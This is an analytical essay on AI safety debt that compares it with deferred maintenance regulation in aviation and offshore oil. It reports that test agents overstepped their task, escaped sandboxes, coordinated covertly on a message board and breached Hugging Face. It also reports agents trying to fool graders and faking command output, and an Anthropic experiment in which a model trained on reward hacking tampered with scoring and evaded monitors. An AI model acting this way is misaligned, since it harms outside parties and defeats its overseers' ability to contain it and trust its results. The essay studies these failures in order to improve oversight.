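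The liner held, and the commission's researchers later estimated that it would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The seven-week delay was short compared with the years of corrosion, but it was nearly as long as the low end of that estimate. Nobody who agreed to the delay knew how little steel was left.

The plant generated electricity normally throughout. A vessel with a hole in its lid down to the liner holds pressure as well as one with most of its lid intact, until the liner bursts and the cooling water escapes at once. The slow decay would therefore have ended in a sudden failure. AI failures can also have a slow stage that is visible only to someone who examines the right part.

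### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are sealed virtual computers, and had turned off the safeguards that would make a public model refuse such tasks. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had internet access.

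The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents with missing files tried to get around their restrictions and began leaving each other notes on the package service | OpenAI reports no response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents at about this time | The leaders of the later response did not learn the significance of this |
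| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the service, and a security tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed the service, and responders found that somebody had taken it over | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a shared password and blocked the known routes |
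| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again by a different route | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the test |

The breach began sixty days after an agent left the first note for the others, and two weeks after the alert of 27 June. Going by these dates, the warning interval was long enough for several inspections. OpenAI's staff did look, and the responders on 27 June worked out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network.

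That knowledge did not reach the leaders handling the July response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them. They treated the crash as a break-in to clean up, and cleared the message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the service. The company says it didn't yet understand what the board and the internet access meant for containment.

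The repair closed the routes that OpenAI knew about, but the agents found another weakness that nobody had known about. The first of the agents that later joined the new message board started work at about 21:00 on 7 July, and just over three hours later agents were back on the internet. A weekly inspection of the rebuilt package service would have come too late. The service was still a shared system connecting sealed sandboxes to the outside world, and OpenAI removed it from this part of its research systems only after the breach.

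On 9 July agents broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, but not into Modal's own platform. Two days later they entered Hugging Face, where they eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of source code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

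The alert of 19 July was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which had continued after Hugging Face locked them out. OpenAI linked that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to learn that it was responsible.

### What the agents were trying to do

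Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account of the breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

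Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to attack through the specified weakness. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

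Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They did not submit them because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have received full marks days before the breach.

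Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A manager who counted on each agent to stay within its task would have had a safeguard that pressure from other agents could weaken.

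At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all of the leading coordinators, and the attack lost most of its force. Nobody has explained why they stopped, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, since the agents had not discussed running out of time. OpenAI did not yet know about the breach, so the attack could have gone further if those runs had continued.

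These findings have limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important without a note. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the copies making mistakes and could not rule out that the copies had misled them.

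### What monitoring would have caught

OpenAI already had protections on its public products that it did not use in these tests. One, called auto-review, has a second model check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later ran it on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company also gave agents the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product, and found that their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall by more than 99 percent. It calls both experiments preliminary.

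Another protection was a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI had used it mainly for internal coding work, not for research tests. The company says its current system "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI substantially expanded that system after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, so the version it had in early July might have done worse.

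The agents also experimented with ways to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent faked results by appearing to run one command while secretly running another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the log accurately recorded a faked result, but a monitor would still have read the fake. The examples were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the transcripts.

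The missing monitor is harder to defend than the missing refusals. A monitor that only observes does not restrict what the model attempts, so OpenAI could have measured the same abilities while watching for agents leaving the sandbox.

### Whether neglect caused the breach

The breach would not have happened as it did if OpenAI had kept its tests closed on 7 July, but every accident depends on some earlier decision to carry on. It is more useful to ask whether work that the company had reason to do would have prevented the breach.

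The events of 8 July showed that repairing the known flaws was not enough. Cutting the package service off from the internet, or watching the agents as they worked, would have been much more likely to work. OpenAI had not publicly promised to do either by a particular date. But the test depended on the safety claim that agents in the sandbox could not reach the internet, and that claim was false from 26 May at the latest. OpenAI therefore had a safety debt from that date, and some of its employees had seen evidence of it.

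The advice of 27 June comes closest to ordinary deferred maintenance, because the on-call staff knew of a problem and let the test run. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The staff may have wanted to keep to a schedule, or may have thought strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test. Because their reasons are unknown, the decision isn't evidence that commercial pressure caused the breach. OpenAI says only that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

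The impossible tasks were another gap, which OpenAI could have closed without new science by removing the tasks that no model had ever solved or by telling agents that they could give up. Removing the tasks has a drawback, because testers sometimes need a task that no current model can solve to test the next one.

Neglect may also have done harm through training. OpenAI trained the research model during May and June, while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. In some training tasks, a model earned a high score by breaking out of its limits. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run that contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

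This was the slow stage of the failure, comparable to the corrosion at Davis-Besse. A monitor that tracked only the total number of unauthorised messages would not have detected it. The early July repair replaced the package service but did not change what the model had learned.

How much that training contributed is still uncertain. OpenAI thinks it probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, because that was outside the agreed scope. METR has called for outsiders to study such root causes, including whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

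### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic tested part of this explanation by deliberately training a model comparable to its Opus line on 80 real reinforcement learning environments in which a model could cheat. In some of them, monitoring had caught a model cheating during an actual training run. In the others, reviewers had found that cheating was possible. Anthropic wanted to see what might happen to a model without the checks it had strengthened during its April freeze.

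The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would take harmful actions to get them. Anthropic placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face breach and the UK AI Security Institute's incident. Another language model simulated the computer systems, so no real systems were at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems, including some belonging to outsiders. In other tests, it would tamper with its own scoring and give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task.

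Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is more useful because the two differ only in the added training. It supports Anthropic's conclusion that a large amount of reward hacking in training can make a model willing to do harm for a high score.

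The phrase "to the same degree" allows for some misbehaviour, and Anthropic's public models had already broken into real systems that year. The experiment also used a high concentration of flawed environments. A developer that mistakenly includes a few in a large training mix will expose its model to far less cheating, and the published summary doesn't specify how much is enough to cause harm. The summary compares the trained model with earlier and public versions, but not with a model given the same amount of extra training on sound environments, which would show more clearly that the flaws were responsible. The model may also have recognised that it was in a simulation.

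The experiment shows that neglected training environments can produce this kind of behaviour. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of its own incidents or anyone else's. Nobody outside OpenAI has the training records needed to determine whether neglected environments produced the behaviour in OpenAI's research model.

### Whether anyone could have stopped the breach in time

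Wallich and Douglas suggest a simple test in *Position*. Harm is containable only if it takes longer to happen than people need to detect the problem and respond to it:

time to harm > time to detect + time to respond

Agents regained access to the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76.5 hours later. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, 276 hours after the agents got out, and its responders began stopping the test about 5.5 hours after that. Detection and response therefore took 281.5 hours, nearly four times as long as the agents needed to do harm, so by this measure OpenAI could not contain the breach.

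Nearly all of the delay was in detection. OpenAI says its present monitor would have alerted the security team a day before the breach. If the team had again needed 5.5 hours, it would have stopped the agents more than 18 hours before the breach. A larger response team could have saved only a few hours.

The alert of 27 June came within about a day of the agents taking control of the package service, and two weeks before the breach, so detection was fast enough. But no response followed that would have contained the agents. Response time has to run until the danger is under control, so it keeps running if staff investigate an alert and then dismiss it. A company with an excellent monitor could appear to meet this standard and still fail it because nobody had the authority, or saw the need, to halt a test.

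Hugging Face had far less time than OpenAI. The agents first ran their own commands on its servers on a Saturday afternoon, and in under 13 hours they had gained high-level access to several groups of its computers. To prevent that, Hugging Face would have had to detect the attack and respond overnight. It locked the agents out on the Monday, six days before OpenAI noticed anything, but they had already copied private data and source code. The harm is done once such material is copied, so a later response can only prevent more of it.

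The time to harm is the hardest number to know in advance. OpenAI could calculate it for July only after the damage was done, and the next model may need less time. A developer that can detect and stop a breakout in ten hours is safe against agents that need three days to cause harm, but not against agents that need six hours. Developers therefore have to apply the test when deciding whether to run each new model, using a cautious guess about how fast that model could work.

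## How postponed work is tracked, limited and caught up

Airlines and oil companies routinely postpone repairs, and the law allows it. An airliner has thousands of parts, and grounding it for a broken reading light would strand passengers without making them safer. The rules limit which repairs can wait, and on what conditions.

### The minimum equipment list

A minimum equipment list names the equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft takes off. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a master list for each type of airliner. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter but not looser and needs FAA approval. Obviously necessary parts such as wings and engines are not on the list, so they always have to work.

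Suppose the weather radar on an airliner fails on the morning of 26 January. Somebody records the fault in the aircraft's log, and a mechanic checks whether the radar is on the list of equipment the aircraft may fly without. If it isn't, the aircraft stays on the ground. If it is, the entry sets conditions, for example that the aircraft may fly only where no thunderstorms are forecast. Some entries also require mechanics to disconnect the faulty part, or pilots to follow a different procedure. The mechanic labels the radar as out of order so that every crew knows about it. The captain can still refuse to fly.

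The list also sets a deadline for the repair. The airline has 3 days for an item in category B, 10 days for category C and 120 days for category D, not counting the day of the log entry. Each entry in category A has its own limit. If the radar is in category C, the airline has until midnight at the end of 5 February, and after that the aircraft can't carry passengers until the radar works. The FAA can authorise an airline to extend deadlines in categories B and C, but the airline must notify the FAA within 24 hours of each extension. The airline can't extend deadlines in categories A and D.

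A short deadline limits how long the aircraft depends on whatever is still working. Suppose one of two identical units has failed and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day. The chance that the second also fails is about 0.03 percent over 3 days, 0.1 percent over 10 days and 1.2 percent over 120 days. Category D is therefore only for equipment that the crew can easily do without.

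Engineers and regulators make most of these decisions long before a part breaks, when no passengers are waiting. At OpenAI, on-call staff had to decide during a test whether the alert of 27 June was a reason to stop. A list written beforehand could have included a rule that a test must end if an agent takes over a shared service.

Even with the list, the airline has to judge the combination of faults before each flight, because two faults that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

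### Overdue safety-critical work offshore

In Britain's offshore industry, each operator schedules its own maintenance, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), judges how well the operator manages late work. HSE uses no universal set of deadlines like the FAA's.

The operator first lists the parts of its installation that could cause a major accident if they failed, or that exist to prevent one, such as gas detectors and emergency valves. It also writes a scheme for verifying that these parts stay in good repair. An independent, competent person reviews both, according to HSE's *Safety critical elements good repair and condition*. HSE has often found that an operator's maintenance database isn't sufficient proof, though some operators say it is.

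If a job on one of these parts will be late, the operator has to assess the risk of waiting. HSE inspects how operators do this, according to a government answer republished on the parliamentary questions website Parallel Parliament. Offshore companies call a job "deferred" only when they have assessed the risk and assigned specialists to manage it. The American accounting definition is broader and would also cover a late job that nobody has assessed.

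The operator also needs a substitute precaution. Samantha Peace, HSE's energy director, told an industry conference that operators who defer critical work should have "something equally effective in place" or else do the work, Energy Voice reported. If a fixed gas detector is out of order, for instance, workers might carry portable ones and stop any welding nearby. The trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK) publishes guidance on such cases in its *Operational Risk Assessment (ORA)*.

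HSE then inspects operators with a poor record more often and in greater depth, based partly on backlog figures that companies voluntarily give OEUK. Inspectors score each operator from 10 (exemplary) to 60 (unacceptable). They raise any failings in a letter or a formal notice, and check that the operator corrects them by the due date. An improvement notice legally requires the operator to fix a problem within a set time. If there is a risk of serious injury, an inspector can issue a prohibition notice, which stops the activity.

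Parallel Parliament gives the scores from inspections of how operators managed their safety-critical equipment, including maintenance backlogs.

| Year | Inspections | Very poor | Poor | Broadly compliant | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26 | 1 | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| 2020 | 22 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 2021 (part of the year) | 19 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 0 |

The share of inspections with a poor or very poor score fell from 38 percent to 16 percent. But HSE doesn't pick operators at random, so the change may partly reflect which ones it inspected.

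SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reports that an HSE inspection programme that ended in 2007 found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. Maslin's *Tackling the backlog* reports that the average installation had about 8,900 hours of overdue safety-critical work in 2014. The pandemic increased backlogs because companies sent fewer workers offshore. The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare ‘alarming’ safety failings in North Sea* reports that the Magnus platform had 17,800 hours of work outstanding at the end of 2022, of which the operator had formally deferred about 10,000. HSE also served an improvement notice on the operator CNR over 36,000 hours of delayed maintenance.

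The number of overdue hours alone is a poor guide to the danger. HSE served a notice on Apache for 25,800 overdue hours across seven installations, or about 3,700 hours each. That is less than half the 2014 average, although the two figures may not count the same work. Energy Voice also reported that nobody had assessed the risk for more than 6,000 of those hours, which is more worrying because Apache could not have known whether that work was trivial or urgent.

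Recent figures are better. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2024* (2024) reports a 29 percent fall in the safety-critical backlog, and OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) says backlog hours kept falling in 2024, with no major oil or gas release for the fifth year running. Minutes of an industry meeting published by HSE (2025) note a small rise in the last quarter of 2024. OEUK has said companies were moving much of the late work into the "deferred" category. If a published total leaves out that category, the reported backlog can shrink without the work being done.

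A minister's list of operators that received improvement notices over maintenance has six entries for 2022/23, three for 2023/24 and two for 2024/25 (Timms 2025, in *Offshore Industry*). The decline could mean that maintenance has improved or that HSE has taken action less often. Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance there nearly doubled in a year, even though companies spent more hours on maintenance in 2025 than in the years before 2024.

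### What makes these limits work

Aviation and offshore oil both start with a list of safety-critical equipment, which makes missed repairs easier to spot. Each postponed job has a deadline, which makes it harder for a temporary arrangement to become permanent. A qualified person must approve the delay and sign for it, and a substitute precaution reduces the risk in the meantime. An outsider can also stop the operation, which matters because the company making the decision would lose money by stopping.

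The British system is weaker than the American airline rules in one respect, because HSE gets the offshore backlog figures through a voluntary scheme. A regulator may also choose not to use its powers, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

An AI developer could adopt most of this without new science. It could decide in advance, for example, that if the monitor on its cybersecurity tests breaks, the tests may continue for at most two days, with no internet access and a person watching. The number of days would be harder to justify. Airlines can estimate how often a backup part fails from records of millions of flights, but developers have no similar records for a monitor that has to catch misbehavior by a new model.

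### The safety debt register

In *Position*, Wallich and Douglas propose a list of this kind for AI, which they call a safety debt register. Each gap has a "debt card" that links a safety claim to the evidence for it and to the organisation's decision about the gap.

A chatbot that becomes an agent shows why the evidence belongs on the card. Suppose that an insurance company's chatbot can only answer questions, and the company claims that it will not reveal one customer's details to another. In 2,000 test conversations, it never did. The company then lets the chatbot read customers' files and send emails. The old test still supports the claim about conversations, but it says nothing about emails. A card for the new gap might look like this, with invented figures:

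| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The assistant never sends a customer's details to anyone else |
| Evidence | 2,000 conversations without a leak, all from before the assistant could send email |
| Gap | Nobody has tested it with files and email |
| Principal | $60,000 to build the tests and correct what they find |
| Interest | $3,000 a month, as more branches connect their own mailboxes |
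| Exposure | $40,000 over three months (a 1 percent chance of a leak that does $4 million of harm) |
| Decision | Launch, but an employee approves every email until the tests are complete |
| Person responsible and date | Head of customer systems, 31 March |

The company could also finish the tests before launching, accept the gap until a set date, or leave out the email tool. Waiting three months adds $9,000 to the repair bill, and the card lists that figure beside the $40,000 exposure. If employees who approve the emails catch nine leaks in ten, the exposure falls to $4,000, and a manager can compare the $36,000 reduction with those employees' wages. On a card for a gap with no known repair, the principal would be blank.

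No developer appears to have said publicly that it uses such a register, which isn't surprising because *Position* is a recent conference paper. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether debt cards change decisions.

A sceptic could say that developers should spend the time a register takes on better tests instead. A register only holds gaps that somebody knows about, and the missing biological screening at Anthropic went unrecorded for eleven months because nobody had noticed it. Wallich and Douglas argue that the register complements existing governance and would help developers anticipate how their evidence will go out of date. That answers the objection well in cases like the insurance chatbot, where a new tool should prompt someone to look at the old card. It does less to answer it when the fault is in a setting that everybody believed was correct, because finding such faults takes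 testing. A developer with a neat register and few testers would be worse off than one with a messy register and many testers.

The other objection is that developers would be assessing their own work. Whoever fills in the card chooses the probability of harm, and changing it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes the exposure look ten times smaller. Wallich and Douglas want the register to collect gaps from the bottom up, and they promise a better treatment of uncertainty than existing approaches. If engineers write the cards, executives may find it harder to say they hadn't heard of a problem, but they would still decide what to do about it. For the register to work as aviation's list does, someone outside the company would have to be able to read the cards and challenge the numbers.

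### Anthropic's security reassignment

The largest catch-up effort a developer has described in 2026 began before that summer's incidents became public. In early April, Anthropic decided that security work should take priority over everything else where necessary, including research. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

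The work was mostly ordinary security hardening. Engineers reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data. They set the company's computing clusters to block unapproved outgoing traffic, made internal services check each other's identity, and retired old configurations. They also improved the activity logs on the company's machines.

Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are a better way to end a catch-up than a fixed date, because a team that falls behind cannot just wait for the date to pass. Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they were or which teams took longer.

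If all 150 engineers stayed for ten weeks, the effort took about 29 person-years, not counting the researchers. That is a serious commitment for a company racing its competitors, but it left out the work that turned out to matter most that summer. "What this work missed was evaluations", Anthropic writes, especially those that outside companies ran for it. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

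Anthropic had therefore blocked outgoing traffic by default on its own computers, but its models were running in a partner's environment where somebody had left the internet connection open. The company says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it disclosed on 30 July. That is true in a narrow sense, because the models never had to break out of anything. But catching up on postponed work closes only the gaps that have been listed, and Anthropic's list apparently did not include its partners' environments.

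After the incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and found that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also reviewed recent tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes that its models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in to outside systems.

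Organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices. Before a test, they should check that the environment has no internet access, then ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision. They should confirm that every task has a solution. They should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no connection, which may be false. A monitor should watch the run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

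Internal and external cybersecurity tests have resumed under these rules. The rules resemble an entry in the minimum equipment list, because testers may still switch off the model's refusals if they put other precautions in place. Anthropic wrote the rules and also decides whether its partners have met them.

### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed safety cases

On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and started it on 28 August. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* attributes the pause to the breach of Hugging Face.

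The second pause was broader. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run began, an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

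OpenAI resumed the work it paused in August. By early October, it did not appear to have announced resuming the work it paused in September.

OpenAI's confidence is a vague condition for restarting training, since the company was presumably confident when it resumed its cybersecurity tests in July and began its largest training run in August. Outsiders can't tell from this condition what OpenAI must fix before training again, or whether it has fixed it. An airline in the same position would have to repair a named part before the aircraft could leave.

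OpenAI has also proposed safety cases before large training runs, which would make the condition more specific. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore operators must already prepare one for each installation, and they are not allowed to operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case.

A safety case written before training would also cover a model the company never plans to release, such as OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI would have had to explain why agents in training could not reach the internet, and someone might then have asked about the package service.

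How useful a safety case is depends on who can reject it. If OpenAI's own managers review it, writing it may still improve their thinking, but the people who want to start the training run would also be judging the argument for starting it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reports. If he is right, an honest reviewer would have to reject some safety cases.

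### Firm promises and dated goals

Anthropic has tried both strict and flexible commitments. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The safeguards were due when a model reached a certain level of ability, rather than on a calendar date. This is close to the rule that equipment not on an airline's minimum equipment list must work before the aircraft can fly.

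Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause over missing safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now publishes a list of dated safety goals instead, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

The case for the change is reasonable. A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, and a strict rule gives the company a reason to decide that its model hasn't reached the threshold. But the old promise had a consequence attached. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which contains the dated goals, says the policy had effectively forced the company to finish the protections it introduced for models that might help make biological weapons. Anthropic hopes public goals will have the same effect, though it doesn't have to pause if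 it misses one.

The record so far is mixed. The table compares the targets in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* as it stood in May with what the company had reported by 19 October.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of extreme security measures | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | On 8 July Anthropic said that a framework it had published met the goal |
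| Systematic checks that training follows Claude's constitution, the document describing how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Red-teaming that beats the public bounty programme | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Automated investigation of cyberattacks that use Claude | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Central records and monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
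| A long list of general security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added |

Anthropic documented the deferral of the first goal well. On 5 May, ten days before the prototypes were due, it postponed them by four and a half months so that the same people could work on the general security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. The entry gives the old date, the new date and the reason, which is more than any developer has published about the rushed tests of earlier years. It doesn't name who approved the delay.

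By October engineers had built a trial version of the company's main systems under extreme security. They had also built a tool that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of model weights. The work seems to have changed the company's mind about networks cut off from the outside. In May it doubted they were feasible within one or two years, but in October it planned to run some models on isolated systems in the near future.

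Of Anthropic's goals, the one on Claude's constitution came closest to being plainly missed. The company had promised a systematic check of its training data. It ran the check on a sample, found nothing that its existing reviews hadn't caught, and stopped doing it routinely. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after it was due and didn't replace it, so its list now has no dated goal for alignment. Dropping a check that finds nothing new may be sensible, but Anthropic says on the same page that it expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

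Anthropic finished the red-teaming goal more than two months early. Its automated system attacked three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, using the same eight questions Anthropic had given human participants. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question and matched it in the other, taking one or two days each instead of weeks or months. The comparison covered only this kind of safeguard, and Anthropic judged the result itself. It says it will publish the details later.

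Anthropic writes that it will try not to weaken a goal "because we simply can't execute". Readers can't check the reasons it gives, but all full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can see an uncensored version of the roadmap. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect members of its board, so they are the closest the roadmap has to outsiders with the power to intervene, though nothing in the published log suggests that they approve changes to the dates.

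### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is probably the strictest law for frontier developers. It requires companies that offer the most capable general models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies, and it can require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission is therefore an outsider that can stop the operation, at least once a company wants to sell the model. It would find it harder to act against a model that a company uses only internally.

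California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, much less than the $12.5 million a week that a delayed launch might cost in the earlier example. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

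These laws set deadlines for reporting accidents, but none appears to set one for finishing overdue safety work, like the three or ten days an airline has to repair a part. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit either. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI told Axios that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public.

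California's SB 53 could still make some deadlines binding, because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company committed in its framework to closing a certain gap by 1 March, missing that date could be a violation. But the company decides whether to include a date, and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has a separate document for complying with the law and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Moving a date on the roadmap therefore probably breaks no law, and a developer that wants to avoid legal trouble has good reason to keep its deadlines out of the enforceable document.
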